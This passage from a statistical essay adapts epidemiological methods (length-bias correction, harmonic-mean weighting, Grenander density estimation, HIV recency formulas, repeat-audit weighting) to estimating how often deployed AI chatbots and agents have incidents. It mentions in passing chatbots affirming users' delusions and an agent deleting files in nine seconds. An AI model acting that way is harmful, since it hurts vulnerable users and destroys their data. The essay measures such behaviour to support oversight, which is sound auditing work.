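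Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), sampled whole sessions instead. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which each user prompt led to about ten actions on average. About 2% of sessions averaged more than 100 actions per prompt, and about one in 2,300 averaged more than 500. If those 2% of sessions had as many prompts as the rest, they would account for at least a fifth of all actions. Sampling by session gives them their true weight of 2%, but yields few of the most extreme ones to study. The study also excluded sessions that ran without a user present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity, so its sample does not represent all Claude Code use either.

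A session can last a long time but contain few messages. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a software vendor's analysis of its own data, found that some of the longest agent runs consisted mostly of waiting. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test to finish. A snapshot is very likely to include such an agent, but a sample of tool calls would mostly miss it. Tool calls are probably the better unit for problems that can occur only when the agent acts, such as deleting a file, because waiting doesn't add to the risk. Time is the better unit when a problem persists, as when a user's private data sits on a public web page.

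### Weighting by the inverse of duration

A session's chance of selection is proportional to its duration, so an auditor can correct the bias by weighting each sampled session by one divided by its duration. *Bandwidth selection for kernel density estimation with length-biased data* (2016) uses these weights to recover the whole distribution of durations. In the deployment's snapshot, the 50,000 short sessions get a weight of 1/3 each and the 50,000 long ones get 1/300. The weights add up to 16,667 for the short sessions and 167 for the long ones, so short sessions make up 99% of the total, the same as their share of sessions started.

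The same weights give the true mean duration. The average of 1/x among live sessions is

∫ (1/x) × x f(x)/μ dx = 1/μ,

because the x's cancel and f(x) integrates to one. So for a snapshot of n sessions with durations x₁ to xₙ, the estimate is

μ = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ),

which is the harmonic mean of the durations. For the deployment this gives 100,000/16,833, or 5.94 minutes, where the ordinary average of the same sessions is 151.5.

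To estimate the incident rate, the auditor can add up the weights directly instead of computing a mean. An hour-long episode has 60 chances to appear in a snapshot taken at a random minute, so each one found counts as 1/60 of an onset per minute. The 200 hour-long episodes contribute 3.3 onsets a minute and the 17 one-minute episodes contribute 16.7 (their unrounded count), for a total of 20 a minute, or 1,200 an hour. The 17 short episodes account for five-sixths of the total, so the estimate depends heavily on how many of them the auditor happens to find.

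Samples of messages work the same way. If the auditor inspected all 18 million messages from one hour, they would weight each message that shows the problem by one divided by the number of such messages in its episode. The 2,000 from short sessions would count for 1/2 each and the 48,000 from long sessions for 1/240 each, giving 1,000 and 200 incidents respectively. With a random sample of one message in a thousand, the auditor would multiply the result by a thousand.

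The weights have to match the quantity the auditor wants to estimate. To estimate the share of sessions that have an incident, the auditor can follow every sampled session to its end, note whether it ever had an episode, and weight it by the inverse of its duration. This gives the correct 0.119%. Applying the same weights but counting only the sessions in an episode at the snapshot gives 0.037%, less than a third of the true share. The weights still restore the right mix of short and long sessions, but most sessions that will have an episode have not yet had one when the auditor looks.

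All of these calculations need each session's full duration, which is unknown until the session ends. A log of finished sessions provides these durations. If the audit samples messages, it can instead count all the messages in the session each sampled message came from, once that session has finished. Anthropic could not have corrected its API sample this way without knowing how many calls belonged to each job.

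Weights also cannot restore sessions that had no chance of selection. Arratia and colleagues give the example of a quantity that equals one with some probability and zero otherwise. After length-biased sampling, it always equals one, whatever the probability was. If some sessions make exactly one tool call and the rest make none, a sample of tool calls looks the same whether 10% or 90% of sessions use a tool. The auditor needs a separate count of sessions to tell the difference.

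### Very short sessions

Inverse weighting has a serious weakness. A very short session is unlikely to appear in a snapshot, but it gets a very large weight if it does.

Suppose automated scripts also open 36,000 one-second sessions an hour in the deployment, which lowers the true mean duration to 5.74 minutes. Only ten of the roughly 100,000 sessions live at any moment are scripted, so an auditor who samples 1,000 live sessions will include a scripted one about one time in ten. Without one, the estimated mean will be around 5.94 minutes, slightly too high. If the sample includes one, that session will have a weight of 60, compared with about 168 for the other 999 combined, and the estimate will fall to about 4.4 minutes.

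The variance of the weights depends on the average of 1/x² among live sessions, which is

∫ (1/x²) × x f(x)/μ dx = (1/μ) ∫ f(x)/x dx.

If the density f is positive at zero, as it is for exponential durations, then f(x)/x behaves like a constant divided by x near zero, and its integral is infinite. The harmonic mean still approaches the true mean as the sample grows, because that requires only a finite average of 1/x. But it converges slowly and erratically, and the usual margin of error is meaningless because it assumes a finite variance.

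Proofs in this field often assume that durations stay above some positive minimum, which limits how large the weights can get. The result that Addona and colleagues use for the accuracy of their estimated incidence rate requires this assumption, and the example of length-biased sampling in *Uniform convergence of the empirical cumulative distribution function under informative selection* also makes it. The assumption is reasonable for dementia, because no case lasts only a few seconds. It is technically true for AI systems, because a model needs some time to produce even one word, but a minimum of a fraction of a second still allows weights thousands of times larger than that of a typical session.

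An auditor can set a higher minimum by counting every session shorter than a minute as one minute. With the automated scripts, this would give an estimate of about 5.94 minutes in nearly every sample, which is 3.5% too high. Many logs already have a built-in minimum. Jellyfish Research reports a median Claude Code session of one minute, but its formula for elapsed time adds a minute to the difference between start and end, so it can't record anything shorter. A ten-second session would therefore get a sixth of its proper weight.

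A minimum recorded duration can cause a larger error in an estimate of incidents. The nine-second deletion at PocketOS would represent 6.7 onsets a minute if a snapshot caught it, but only one if it were recorded as lasting a minute. If most incidents were that short, the estimated rate would be too low by a factor of almost seven. Redefining the episode to last until the end of the session, as suggested earlier for file deletions, helps only if the deletion usually happens well before the end.

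Sampling messages avoids infinite variance because every sampled session has at least one message, so its weight cannot exceed one. The variance may still be large if most sessions have one or two messages and a few have thousands.

Another solution is to add a small random sample from the list of sessions started. A thousand starts in the original deployment would include about 990 short sessions and ten long ones, while a thousand live sessions would include about 500 of each. The sample of starts would show how common very short sessions are, and the sample of live sessions would provide enough long ones to study. *Bayesian Nonparametric Density Estimation under Length Bias* notes that Yehuda Vardi worked out in 1982 how to combine an ordinary sample with a length-biased one.

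### When the length-weighted figure is the right one

The auditor should leave the snapshot unweighted when the question is about time or activity. In the deployment, episodes take up 0.217% of all session time. If a chatbot that affirms a delusion does more harm the longer it continues, this share is a better guide to the total harm than the number of incidents, because it counts an hour of affirmation 60 times as much as a minute. The damage from a file deletion depends little on how long the deletion takes, so the number of incidents is more useful in that case.

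The snapshot also gives the workload of responding to episodes as they happen. If each live episode needed one human reviewer until it ended, the deployment would need about 217 reviewers on duty. Calculating this from the 1,200 onsets an hour would also require the mean duration.

Per-message and per-call figures have similar uses. Anthropic describes its sample as reflecting the volume of agent activity, which is what matters for some decisions. For example, a developer considering a rule that agents must ask permission before any irreversible action would want to know how many requests the rule would generate. At a rate of 0.8% of tool calls, it would generate about 8,000 requests per million calls, however those calls are divided into jobs.

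Length bias can help an auditor who is looking for examples to study. Following 1,000 live sessions to their end would turn up about ten incidents, almost all of them in agent jobs, compared with about one from reading 1,000 sessions chosen at random from the deployment's list of session starts.

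## How can durations be inferred from a single snapshot?

The transcript of a live session shows when an episode began but not when it will end. If an auditor at noon finds a chatbot affirming a delusion in an episode that began at 11:40, the elapsed duration is 20 minutes, but the full duration could be 21 minutes or three hours. The auditor needs the mean duration of all episodes to convert the snapshot into an incident rate, but has only elapsed durations.

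The average elapsed time of episodes in a snapshot usually differs from their average full duration. A snapshot is more likely to catch long episodes, which raises the average, but it catches each one partway through, which lowers it. If episodes start at a steady rate, these errors cancel only when the standard deviation of full durations equals their mean.

### The distribution of elapsed durations

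In a steady state, the same number of episodes begins every minute, so the snapshot contains fewer episodes from earlier minutes only because some have ended. As before, let λ be the onset rate, μ the mean duration, and S(u) the chance that an episode lasts longer than u. Of the λ episodes that began in a given minute, u minutes ago, λS(u) are still in progress. The total in progress is λμ. Dividing the first by the second gives the density of elapsed durations:

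h(u) = S(u)/μ.

In the invented deployment, the density is 9.2% per minute (20/217) for the first minute and 1.5% per minute (3.3/217) for the rest of the hour.

A snapshot is equally likely to catch an episode at any point in its life. Van Es, Klaassen and Mokveld, in *A Comparison of Information Concerning the Regression Parameter in The Accelerated Failure*, therefore describe the elapsed duration as the full duration of a caught episode multiplied by a random fraction between 0 and 1. That fraction averages one half. Because of length bias, the full durations of caught episodes average μ(1 + CV²), where CV is again the coefficient of variation. So

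mean elapsed duration = μ(1 + CV²)/2.

In the deployment, this comes to 27.7 minutes.

### Using the mean, or doubling it

An auditor might estimate μ as the mean elapsed duration, or as twice that mean, reasoning that episodes are on average halfway through at the time of the snapshot. Whether either estimate is accurate depends on how much durations vary.

| Episode durations | CV | Mean elapsed duration | Doubled |
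|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0 | 0.5μ | μ |
| Exponential | 1 | μ | 2μ |
| Invented deployment | 2.03 | 2.56μ | 5.12μ |

The mean elapsed duration equals the true mean duration if durations are exponentially distributed, and doubling it is correct only if all episodes last equally long. In the deployment, using the mean elapsed duration gives 469 onsets an hour and doubling it gives 234, but the true number is 1,200. If episodes varied as much as Claude Code turns appear to, based on the rough lognormal estimate given earlier, the mean elapsed duration would be nearly three times the true mean. It would be infinite if durations had infinite variance.

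Using the median instead of the mean doesn't solve the problem. In *Prevalence of healthcare-associated infections, estimated incidence and composite antimicrobial resistance index*, Suetens, Latour and colleagues (2018) estimated how long infections last in European care homes by doubling the median elapsed duration. This is also correct if all infections last equally long, but if durations are exponential it gives 1.39 times the true mean duration, which makes the incidence estimate 28% too low. In the deployment, the median elapsed duration is 27.5 minutes, almost the same as the mean, and doubling it gives an estimate of about 236 onsets an hour. The midpoint between the mean and median, which Vicentini and colleagues used in Italy, would be no more accurate than either.

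Doubling the mean elapsed duration works much better if the auditor first groups episodes that are likely to have similar durations. The mean is half a minute in the deployment's short sessions and 30 minutes in its long ones, so doubling gives durations of one minute and one hour. Both are correct, and together they give 1,200 onsets an hour. Real episodes within a group won't all be equally long, but sorting them by session type should usually remove some of the variation.

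Elapsed durations are also a poor substitute for full durations in inverse weighting. Vicentini and colleagues weighted each patient by 1/(days since admission + 1), which lowered their estimate of annual infections in Italian hospitals from about 727,000 to 404,000. These weights are highest for patients who have just arrived and have had little time to catch an infection. If an auditor used the same weights in the deployment, with minutes instead of days, the prevalence would fall from 0.217% to 0.023%, which is a fifth of the true share of sessions that have an incident. Vicentini and colleagues then applied Rhame and Sudderth's formula, which already corrects for length bias when its durations are right, so they probably corrected for the same bias twice.

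### The density at zero

A better method uses only the left-hand edge of the distribution. Every episode lasts longer than zero, so S(0) = 1 and the density of elapsed durations at zero is 1/μ. Turning this around gives

μ = 1/h(0).

This holds for any distribution of durations with a finite mean, so the auditor doesn't need to know the CV.

The same relation gives the whole distribution of durations, because S(u) = h(u)/h(0). *Nonparametric confidence intervals for monotone functions* (2014) applies it to French women who were trying to become pregnant and reported how many months they had been trying. Dividing the density at a given number of months by the density at zero gives the share of all attempts that last longer than that number of months, whether they end in pregnancy or in giving up. In the deployment, the density just after one minute is a sixth of the density at zero, because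 a sixth of episodes last longer than a minute.

Estimating the density at zero takes care because the data lie on only one side of zero. The usual tool is the Grenander estimator, which is the non-increasing density that makes the observed durations most likely. The density can't increase because, of the episodes that start in any given minute, the number still in progress can only fall as time passes. *Bayesian estimation of a decreasing density* (2018) describes how to compute this estimate. The auditor plots, for each elapsed duration, the share of caught episodes that have lasted that long or less, which gives a rising staircase. The estimated density at each point is the slope of an imaginary string stretched over the top of the staircase.

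If the auditor records durations in whole minutes, the estimator averages the counts for neighbouring minutes whenever the earlier minute has the higher count. Suppose a snapshot contained 15 episodes that began in the last minute and 25 that began in the minute before. In a steady state, only chance could produce more episodes from the earlier minute. The estimator would replace both counts with 20, provided every minute before those two had fewer than 20.

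With exact times, however, the Grenander estimator fails at zero, the point the auditor needs. Suppose the latest of 217 episodes began half a second before the snapshot. The estimated onset rate is then at least one per half-second, or 7,200 an hour. In the deployment, an episode begins every three seconds on average, so this would happen in about 15% of snapshots. A larger sample doesn't help, because even in very large samples the estimate at zero is at least twice the true density half the time. *On the Grenander estimator at zero* (2009) attributes the problem to the difficulty of distinguishing a density that is finite at zero from a decreasing density that is infinite there. One solution is to measure the slope slightly away from zero. Rounding to whole minutes has a similar effect, because the initial slope then depends on many episodes instead of possibly just one.

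### Results from hospital surveys

Hospital surveys record the onset of infections in whole days, which makes the method easy to apply. Zacher, Haller and colleagues (2019), in *Application of a new methodology and R package reveals a high burden*, used it on a 2011 survey of German hospitals. They estimated the share of current infections that were in their first day, then divided one by that share to get the mean duration in days. A share of one tenth, for example, gives a mean duration of ten days.

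The method needs many infections, because only a small share will be in their first day. The representative German sample had only 394 infected patients across five types of infection, so the researchers estimated durations from a larger but less representative sample with 1,688. They also combined the Grenander estimate with the mean elapsed duration, giving the Grenander estimate more weight in larger samples. They estimated mean durations between 9 and 15 days, depending on the type of infection, and a total of 478,222 infections a year (95% uncertainty interval 421,350 to 537,787).

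Combining the two estimates gives a more stable result but brings back some of the bias of the mean. This may be acceptable for hospital infections if their durations don't vary too much. In the deployment, weighting the two estimates equally would give a duration of 19.3 minutes and about 670 onsets an hour.

*Overview of the prevtoinc package* (Willrich, 2019) uses two simulated surveys to show how the estimators behave. In both, the true mean duration was eight days, with little variation between infections.

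| | Survey of 5,000 patients | Survey of 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Infected patients | 242 | 489 |
| Grenander estimate | 7.81 days | 6.27 days |
| Mean elapsed duration | 5.05 days | 4.81 days |
| Median elapsed duration | 5 days | 5 days |

The mean and median hardly change between the surveys, but they are wrong both times. The Grenander estimate is much closer to the true value in the smaller survey but clearly too low in the larger one. An estimate of 6.27 days corresponds to 78 infections in their first day, when about 61 would be expected. The error comes from chance in a single count, so doubling the number of patients made such an error less likely but didn't rule it out.

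For the smaller survey, Willrich also reports a naive estimate of 9.31 days, which is what 26 first-day infections would give. The Grenander estimate of 7.81 days corresponds to 31 a day, so the following days must have had more infections than the first, and the estimator averaged them. This averaging can raise the first-day count but never lower it, so the estimator tends to make durations slightly too short and incidence slightly too high when counts are small.

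Suetens and colleagues surveyed 310,755 patients in 1,209 European hospitals. They used the older approach for their main results and the Grenander estimator as a check. The two methods gave similar totals for Europe but differed for a few countries. This agreement is reassuring for hospitals, but it may not carry over to AI sessions, because the plain mean is roughly right whenever the CV is close to 1.

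To estimate the share of sessions that go wrong, the auditor also needs the average length of a session. Zacher and colleagues suggest using the same method for hospital stays as for infections when a survey records how long each patient has been in hospital, because the errors in the two might cancel. With the mean elapsed duration, they cancel only if stays and infections have the same CV. In the deployment, session lengths vary much more than episode durations, so the estimated share is five times too high, as it was with full durations from the snapshot. Using the density at zero for both durations gives the correct 0.119%, because each estimate is correct without relying on errors to cancel.

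### Counting recent onsets

Of the 217 episodes in the deployment's snapshot, 20 began in the last minute. The density of episode ages at zero is 20/217 per minute, and the mean duration is its reciprocal, 10.83 minutes (using the unrounded count of 216.7), which equals the true mean. By Little's law, dividing the 217 episodes by 10.83 minutes gives 20 onsets a minute.

The total of 217 cancels out, so the method amounts to taking the 20 episodes that began in the last minute, a count the auditor already had, and multiplying by 60. The other 197 episodes affect the answer only when the Grenander estimator uses some of them to smooth the count. An auditor who can date onsets therefore doesn't need the mean duration.

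The count is complete only if every episode that began within the window is still in progress at the snapshot. In general, a window of length w contains

λ × ∫ S(u) du, with u running from 0 to w,

so dividing the count by w gives the onset rate multiplied by the average chance of surviving to the snapshot. A longer window catches more episodes but misses more of those that have already ended.

| Window before the snapshot | Episodes found | Estimated onsets per hour | Standard error |
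|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3.3 | 1,200 | 657 |
| 1 minute | 20 | 1,200 | 268 |
| 5 minutes | 33 | 400 | 69 |
| 15 minutes | 67 | 267 | 33 |
| 1 hour | 217 | 217 | 15 |

The choice of window involves a trade-off between bias and variance. The ten-second window gives the correct rate on average, but about one snapshot in 28 would find no episodes at all. The one-hour window gives nearly the same estimate every time, but that estimate is less than a fifth of the true rate. The small standard errors of the longer windows can mislead, because they measure only how much the estimate would vary between snapshots. An auditor who used five minutes might report 400 onsets an hour, plus or minus about 140, and be off by a factor of three.

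The best window is the longest one that almost every episode outlasts. An auditor who doesn't know how long that is can calculate the rate for several windows. Apart from chance variation, the estimates can only stay level or fall as the window lengthens. If they are level from ten seconds to a minute and then drop, as in the deployment, few episodes last between ten seconds and a minute. Episodes shorter than ten seconds could still be missing from all the estimates.

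A five-minute window would work if the auditor knew from another source how many of the episodes that began in it had already ended. In the deployment, an episode is in progress for an average of 1.67 of its first five minutes, because every episode lasts at least one minute and a sixth of them last at least four more. Dividing the 33 episodes found by 1.67 minutes instead of five again gives about 20 onsets a minute.

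### Recency tests for HIV

HIV researchers use a version of this correction. An HIV infection lasts for life, so a population survey finds mostly old infections, and patients often don't know when they caught the virus. Researchers test infected people's blood for signs of recent infection, such as antibodies that do not yet bind strongly to the virus. Someone who tests "recent" probably caught the virus within the past several months.

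The window is then a property of the test. Its mean duration of recent infection is the average time that people test as recently infected after they are infected. Researchers estimate it from people whose infection dates they know fairly well. *Mean Recency Period for Estimation of HIV-1 Incidence with the BED-Capture EIA* gives 198 days for BED, a widely used early test, and 240 days for another.

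Suppose a survey of 10,000 people finds 8,000 without HIV and 2,000 with it, 60 of whom test as recently infected. If people test as recently infected for an average of 130 days, or 0.356 years, the incidence is 60/(8,000 × 0.356), or 2.1% a year among uninfected people. If that average were only 30 days, the same survey would be expected to find about 14 recent infections, too few for a precise estimate.

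Early recency tests overstated incidence because some people who had been infected for years still tested recent. The share of long-standing infections that test recent, called the false-recent rate, ranged from 0.8% in southern Vietnam to 16% in Uganda, according to *More and Better Information to Tackle HIV Epidemics*. The reasons it lists include virus subtype, antibody levels and the use of HIV drugs. In a survey with 2,000 long-standing infections, a rate of 16% would produce 320 false recent results. Researchers who used a mean duration of 130 days and did not correct for these results would report an incidence of 11% a year even if nobody had been infected recently.

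Kassanjee, McWalter and colleagues (2012), in *A New General Biomarker-Based Incidence Estimator*, correct for this by introducing a cut-off time T, which is usually two years. Time spent testing recent before T counts towards the mean duration, and any recent result after T is false. *Cross-sectional estimates revealed high HIV incidence in Botswana rural communities* writes the estimator as

I = (R − βP) / (N(Ω − βT)),

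with slightly different symbols. Here R is the number of people who test recent, P the number with HIV, N the number without it, Ω the mean duration of recent infection and β the false-recent rate.

The formula comes from adding the true and false recent results. If incidence is I, about I × N × Ω people test recent because their infection is recent. About I × N × T people were infected within the past T years, which leaves P − I × N × T long-standing infections, and a share β of these test recent by mistake. Setting the sum equal to R and solving for I gives the estimator. In the survey above, correcting for a false-recent rate of 1%, with T set to two years, lowers the estimated incidence from 2.1% to 1.5%.

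Even a small false-recent rate matters when old infections greatly outnumber new ones. Researchers also have to measure this rate in the population they are studying. *HIV incidence among sexual health clinic attendees in England* did this by checking how many patients diagnosed more than a year earlier still tested as recent. *How Should We Best Estimate the Mean Recency Duration for the BED* concludes that, for the BED test, the false-recent rate is a more serious problem than the mean duration. Newer methods combine several tests. The combination in *Population-level HIV incidence estimates using a combination of synthetic cohort and recency*, a study in South Africa, had a mean duration of 217 days and a false-recent rate of 0.17%.

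An AI auditor could face the same problem. Suppose the auditor sees only the last minute of each live session in the deployment, plus enough earlier text to judge whether an episode was already under way. In 5% of older episodes, the chatbot happened to behave well in that earlier text, so the episode looks new. There are 197 older episodes, so about ten of them join the 20 that really are new, and the estimate rises from 1,200 to 1,790 onsets an hour. The HIV formula corrects this. Leaving out N, because the auditor wants the total number of onsets, and setting both Ω and T to one minute gives

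(29.8 − 0.05 × 216.7) / (1 − 0.05) = 20 onsets a minute.

To estimate the 5%, the auditor would need full transcripts of some episodes known to be old.

### Bounds when only a range of durations is known

If the auditor can't date onsets, a plausible range for the mean duration still gives a range for the incident rate. In the deployment, a mean duration of 5 to 20 minutes would imply 650 to 2,600 onsets an hour, or 0.064% to 0.257% of sessions started. The estimated rate is inversely proportional to the assumed mean duration, so a fourfold uncertainty about duration produces a fourfold uncertainty about the rate.

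The auditor should be clear about whether the duration range applies to the mean or to individual episodes. If the auditor knows only that each episode lasts between one minute and one hour, the mean could be anywhere in that range, and the rate could be from 217 to 13,000 an hour.

Session lengths give a lower bound on the onset rate even when episode durations are unknown, because an episode can't last longer than its session. The 17 episodes in short sessions last at most three minutes, which implies at least 333 onsets an hour. The 200 in long sessions last at most five hours, which adds at least 40, for a total of at least 373. Applying the five-hour limit to all 217 episodes would give a lower bound of only 43.

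If the auditor can date onsets even roughly, counts of recent episodes raise the lower bound on the onset rate. Apart from chance variation, the number of episodes found that began in a given window, divided by the window's length, can't exceed the true onset rate, because some of those that began then may have ended before the snapshot. A log that shows only which episodes began in the last five minutes therefore gives a lower bound of 400 an hour. If the auditor also has reason to believe that at least a sixth of episodes last five minutes or more, the rate can be at most six times that, or 2,400 an hour.

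An upper bound on the onset rate always requires some assumption about short episodes. If episodes could be as short as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, 217 episodes in progress could mean up to 87,000 onsets an hour. Only 20 of them began in the last minute, which reduces the maximum to 8,000 an hour, since each episode stays visible for at least nine seconds. If onsets were dated to the second, the auditor could count those in the last nine seconds without missing any, but that window would contain only about three episodes.

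## What do follow-up, repeat audits and linked logs add?

An auditor can learn the full durations of the episodes found in a snapshot by following them until they end. For example, if a snapshot at noon finds 217 episodes in progress, the auditor can wait an hour and note when each one ends. Epidemiologists call this design a prevalent cohort study with follow-up because it starts with people who already have the disease.

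### Following caught episodes to their end

Addona and colleagues worked out how to estimate incidence from such a study. For AI sessions, the auditor inspects s live sessions and finds n of them in an episode. The auditor records how long each of these n episodes has lasted so far, then follows it until it ends or the follow-up period runs out. Statisticians call an episode censored if it is still going when follow-up stops.

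The likelihood, meaning the probability of the data given the unknown quantities, is then a product of two parts:

L = [Pⁿ (1 − P)ˢ⁻ⁿ] × [a factor of f(x)/μ or S(c)/μ for each caught episode].

The first part depends only on the prevalence P, and the second only on how long episodes last. An episode that ended after x minutes contributes f(x)/μ, where f is the density of durations among all episodes and μ is their mean. An episode still in progress at age c contributes S(c)/μ, where S(c) is the chance that an episode lasts longer than c. Dividing by μ corrects for length bias.

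Because the two parts share no unknowns, the auditor can maximise them separately. The first gives P̂ = n/s, the second gives an estimate μ̂ of the mean duration, and the estimated incidence rate is P̂/μ̂. Little's law gives the same formula, but the derivation also shows that no other estimate is more precise in large samples if the onset rate is constant, and that the errors in P̂ and μ̂ are independent in large samples. If the relative standard error is 3% for the prevalence and 4% for the mean duration, it is about 5% for the rate.

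If every caught episode ends during follow-up, μ̂ is the harmonic mean of the full durations, which is 10.83 minutes in the invented deployment. A shorter follow-up can also work. After 15 minutes, the 17 short-session episodes and 50 of the 200 long-session ones have ended. The other 150 are still going, at ages between 15 and 60 minutes. The only completed duration longer than those ages is one hour, so the method assigns all 150 to one hour and again gives 10.83 minutes.

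### Why ordinary survival methods fail

Medical researchers usually handle incomplete follow-up with the Kaplan–Meier method, which assumes that the time at which follow-up stops is unrelated to how long a case lasts. That assumption fails for episodes found in a snapshot. An episode's full duration is the time elapsed before the snapshot plus the time remaining, and its age when follow-up stops is the same elapsed time plus the follow-up period. Because both include the elapsed time, they are correlated. *Asymptotic behavior of the unconditional NPMLE of the length-biased survivor function* calls this kind of censoring "informative".

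Suppose a snapshot catches 100 half-hour episodes and 100 hour-long ones, and the auditor follows them all for 15 minutes. Half of the half-hour episodes were under 15 minutes old when caught, so follow-up stops before they reach the half-hour mark. The same happens to only a quarter of the hour-long ones. Of the remaining episodes, 50 end at the half-hour mark and 75 continue past it. The Kaplan–Meier method therefore estimates that 40% of the episodes caught last half an hour, when 50% do.

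The method also ignores length bias. Half-hour and hour-long episodes are equally common in a snapshot, so the caught episodes average 45 minutes. To be equally common, half-hour episodes must begin twice as often as hour-long ones, so the mean for all episodes is 40 minutes. The method would give a mean of 48 minutes, while the likelihood above gives exactly 40.

### Dementia in Canada

Addona and colleagues applied their method to the 1991 Canadian survey that found dementia in 821 of 10,263 people aged 65 or over. The answers to three questions gave an approximate date of onset for each case. A second phase, completed in 1996, established which patients had died and when. The estimated mean time from onset to death was 4.75 years.

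The researchers used a prevalence of 6.6% instead of the raw 8%, because the survey had deliberately included extra people over 85. Dividing 0.066 by 4.75 years gives 13.9 new cases per 1,000 person-years, with a 95% confidence interval of 12.5 to 15.3. They also estimated rates by age.

| Age at onset | Cases | Mean survival (years) | New cases per 1,000 person-years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
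| 65–74 | 164 | 7.97 | 3.35 (2.72–3.99) |
| 75–84 | 381 | 5.16 | 22.99 (19.92–26.04) |
| 85 and over | 276 | 3.50 | 85.86 (70.52–101.20) |

These rates do not quite match the overall figure. Their average, weighted by each group's share of the population, is 16.8 per 1,000, the same as the raw prevalence of 8% would give. The age-specific rates use raw counts from the survey, so at least some of them are probably too high. An auditor who deliberately over-samples agent jobs would have to correct for it in every figure, including the breakdowns.

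The survey's researchers also re-examined people who had been free of dementia in 1991, which allowed a direct count of new cases. This count gave a rate of about 10.5 new cases per 1,000 person-years, a quarter below the estimate from prevalence. Addona and colleagues regard the direct count as too low because nobody could tell whether people who died between the two examinations had developed dementia first. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gap it explains.

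### What repeat snapshots miss

An auditor who takes snapshots at intervals and counts the episodes that are new since the last audit has the same problem. In the deployment, suppose the second snapshot comes 30 minutes after the first. Of the 200 long-session episodes in progress, 100 are new. All 17 short-session episodes are new, because none is more than a minute old. The auditor therefore counts 117 new episodes but misses another 483 short ones that began and ended between the two audits. This gives an estimate of about 233 episodes an hour, when the true rate is 1,200.

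A longer interval between audits gives a lower uncorrected rate, as does a longer window before a single snapshot. Audits every five minutes would find 400 onsets an hour, and daily audits would find nine. *Differential impact of malaria control interventions on P. falciparum and P. vivax*, a comparison of groups of children in Papua New Guinea, reports that its measure of new infections is affected by both how often blood is sampled and how long infections last. A company that switched from half-hourly to five-minute audits would seem to have 70% more incidents, even if its model behaved exactly as before.

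The chance of missing an episode is easy to calculate. Let Δ be the time between audits and x the length of an episode. If x is less than Δ, an audit catches the episode only if it begins within the last x minutes before that audit. When onsets are equally likely at any point between audits, the chance of this is x/Δ, so the chance of missing the episode is

1 − x/Δ.

No episode longer than Δ can escape. With half-hourly audits, the auditor misses a one-minute episode 29 times out of 30.

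To correct the count, the auditor gives each new episode shorter than Δ a weight of Δ/x, and each longer one a weight of 1. The 17 short episodes (16.7 before rounding) then count as 500, and the 100 long ones count as 100. The total is 600 in half an hour, or 1,200 an hour. The auditor has to follow each short episode to its end to learn its full length. One interval gives a standard error of about 246 an hour, because the estimate depends on so few short episodes. Averaging a day of half-hourly audits would reduce it to about 35.

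If the auditor can date onsets, a single snapshot already shows which episodes began in the last half hour. Repeat audits therefore help mainly when the transcript doesn't show when an episode began, or when the auditor wants more data than one snapshot provides.

Ecologists make much the same correction when they estimate how many birds wind turbines kill, because scavengers remove some carcasses between searches. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Small-Passerine Fatalities from Collision with Turbines* divides the number of carcasses found by the chance that a carcass is still there and that a searcher sees it. *Incidental eagle carcass detection can contribute to fatality estimation* also allows for the share of the site searched, and approximates the overall chance of detection as

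g ≈ p × r × a,

where p is the chance of noticing a carcass that is present, r the chance that it persists until someone could find it, and a the share of carcasses in places where people look. With half-hourly audits of the deployment, r averages 19.4% across all episodes. An auditor who reads a random tenth of live sessions and overlooks nothing will find about 12 new episodes per audit. Dividing by 0.194 × 0.1 gives the correct 600.

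r has to be estimated from information about durations, because it can't be estimated from the count. *Identifiability and model misspecification for modelling recurrent infections* found the same limit in simulated malaria records. When each recurrence had some chance of going unrecorded, the data determined only the product of the infection rate and the chance that a recurrence was recorded. Similarly, a count of 233 new episodes an hour could mean 1,200 onsets with a 19% chance of detection, or 233 onsets that were all detected.

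### Modelling the changes nobody saw

Some researchers use a model to try to fill the gaps between surveys. *Malaria Incidence Rates from Time Series of 2-Wave Panel Surveys* (Castro, Maheu-Giroux and colleagues, 2016) used blood tests from people in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania, who took part in two or more surveys. The surveys were 6 to 12 months apart, so someone could catch malaria, recover and catch it again without either survey detecting it.

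The usual model has two states, infected and uninfected, with a constant rate of movement in each direction. Researchers choose the two rates that best reproduce the changes between surveys. The model cannot fit data in which people infected at the first survey are less likely to be infected at the second than people who were uninfected at the first. This happened often in Dar es Salaam, where the programme treated everyone who tested positive. Castro and colleagues therefore assumed two kinds of people, a careful majority and a minority who rarely used bed nets or finished their treatment.

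In the ward of Buguruni, three of 83 uninfected people were infected 49 weeks later. Dividing that share by the number of weeks gives a crude rate of 0.0007 infections per person per week, while the model gives 0.0039. An upward correction is surely right, but its size depends largely on an assumption. None of the 13 people infected at the first survey was infected at the second. In such cases the model multiplies the crude rate by about five, and that multiple comes from a constant that the researchers set by judgement at 0.008. If they had chosen 0.08, the multiple would be less than three.

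Comparing only the totals of two snapshots gives even less information. Both snapshots of the deployment show 217 episodes, which means only that as many episodes ended as began between them. *On the error of incidence estimation from prevalence data* (2014) reconstructs the incidence of a hypothetical incurable disease from two surveys with perfect data, and finds errors caused by the design alone.

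The auditor also has to decide what to do about sessions that end between audits. *Discrimination performance in illness-death models with interval-censored disease data* (2025) discusses patients whose doctors look for metastases only at scheduled X-rays. If the last X-ray was clear and the patient then died, nobody knows whether the cancer had spread. Similarly, if a session was clean at noon and closed at 12:20, the auditor can't tell whether an incident occurred in those 20 minutes unless someone kept the transcript. In the deployment, nine in ten short sessions begin and end between half-hourly audits, so the auditor never sees them.

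### Grouping requests into sessions

Stored logs can fill these gaps if the auditor can tell which requests belong together. Anthropic has no reliable way to do this for its API and has called for industry-wide research on linking methods that protect privacy.

In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) reconstructed sessions from a log of 14.44 million requests that AI agents sent to DeepResearchGym, a search service for researchers, between June and December 2025. The log recorded each request's text, time and internet address, but nothing about the agent that sent it. Analysts of human web searches usually start a new session after 30 minutes without activity. Ning and colleagues considered a time limit alone unreliable, because agents can send several requests in parallel.

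Instead, they used a language model to label whether pairs of nearby requests from the same address belonged to the same research task. They trained a smaller classifier on about 200,000 of these pairs. The classifier scored each new request against the latest request in every open session from that address. The request joined the best-matching session if the score was at least 0.5 and no more than ten minutes had passed. Otherwise it started a new session. This produced 3.97 million sessions.

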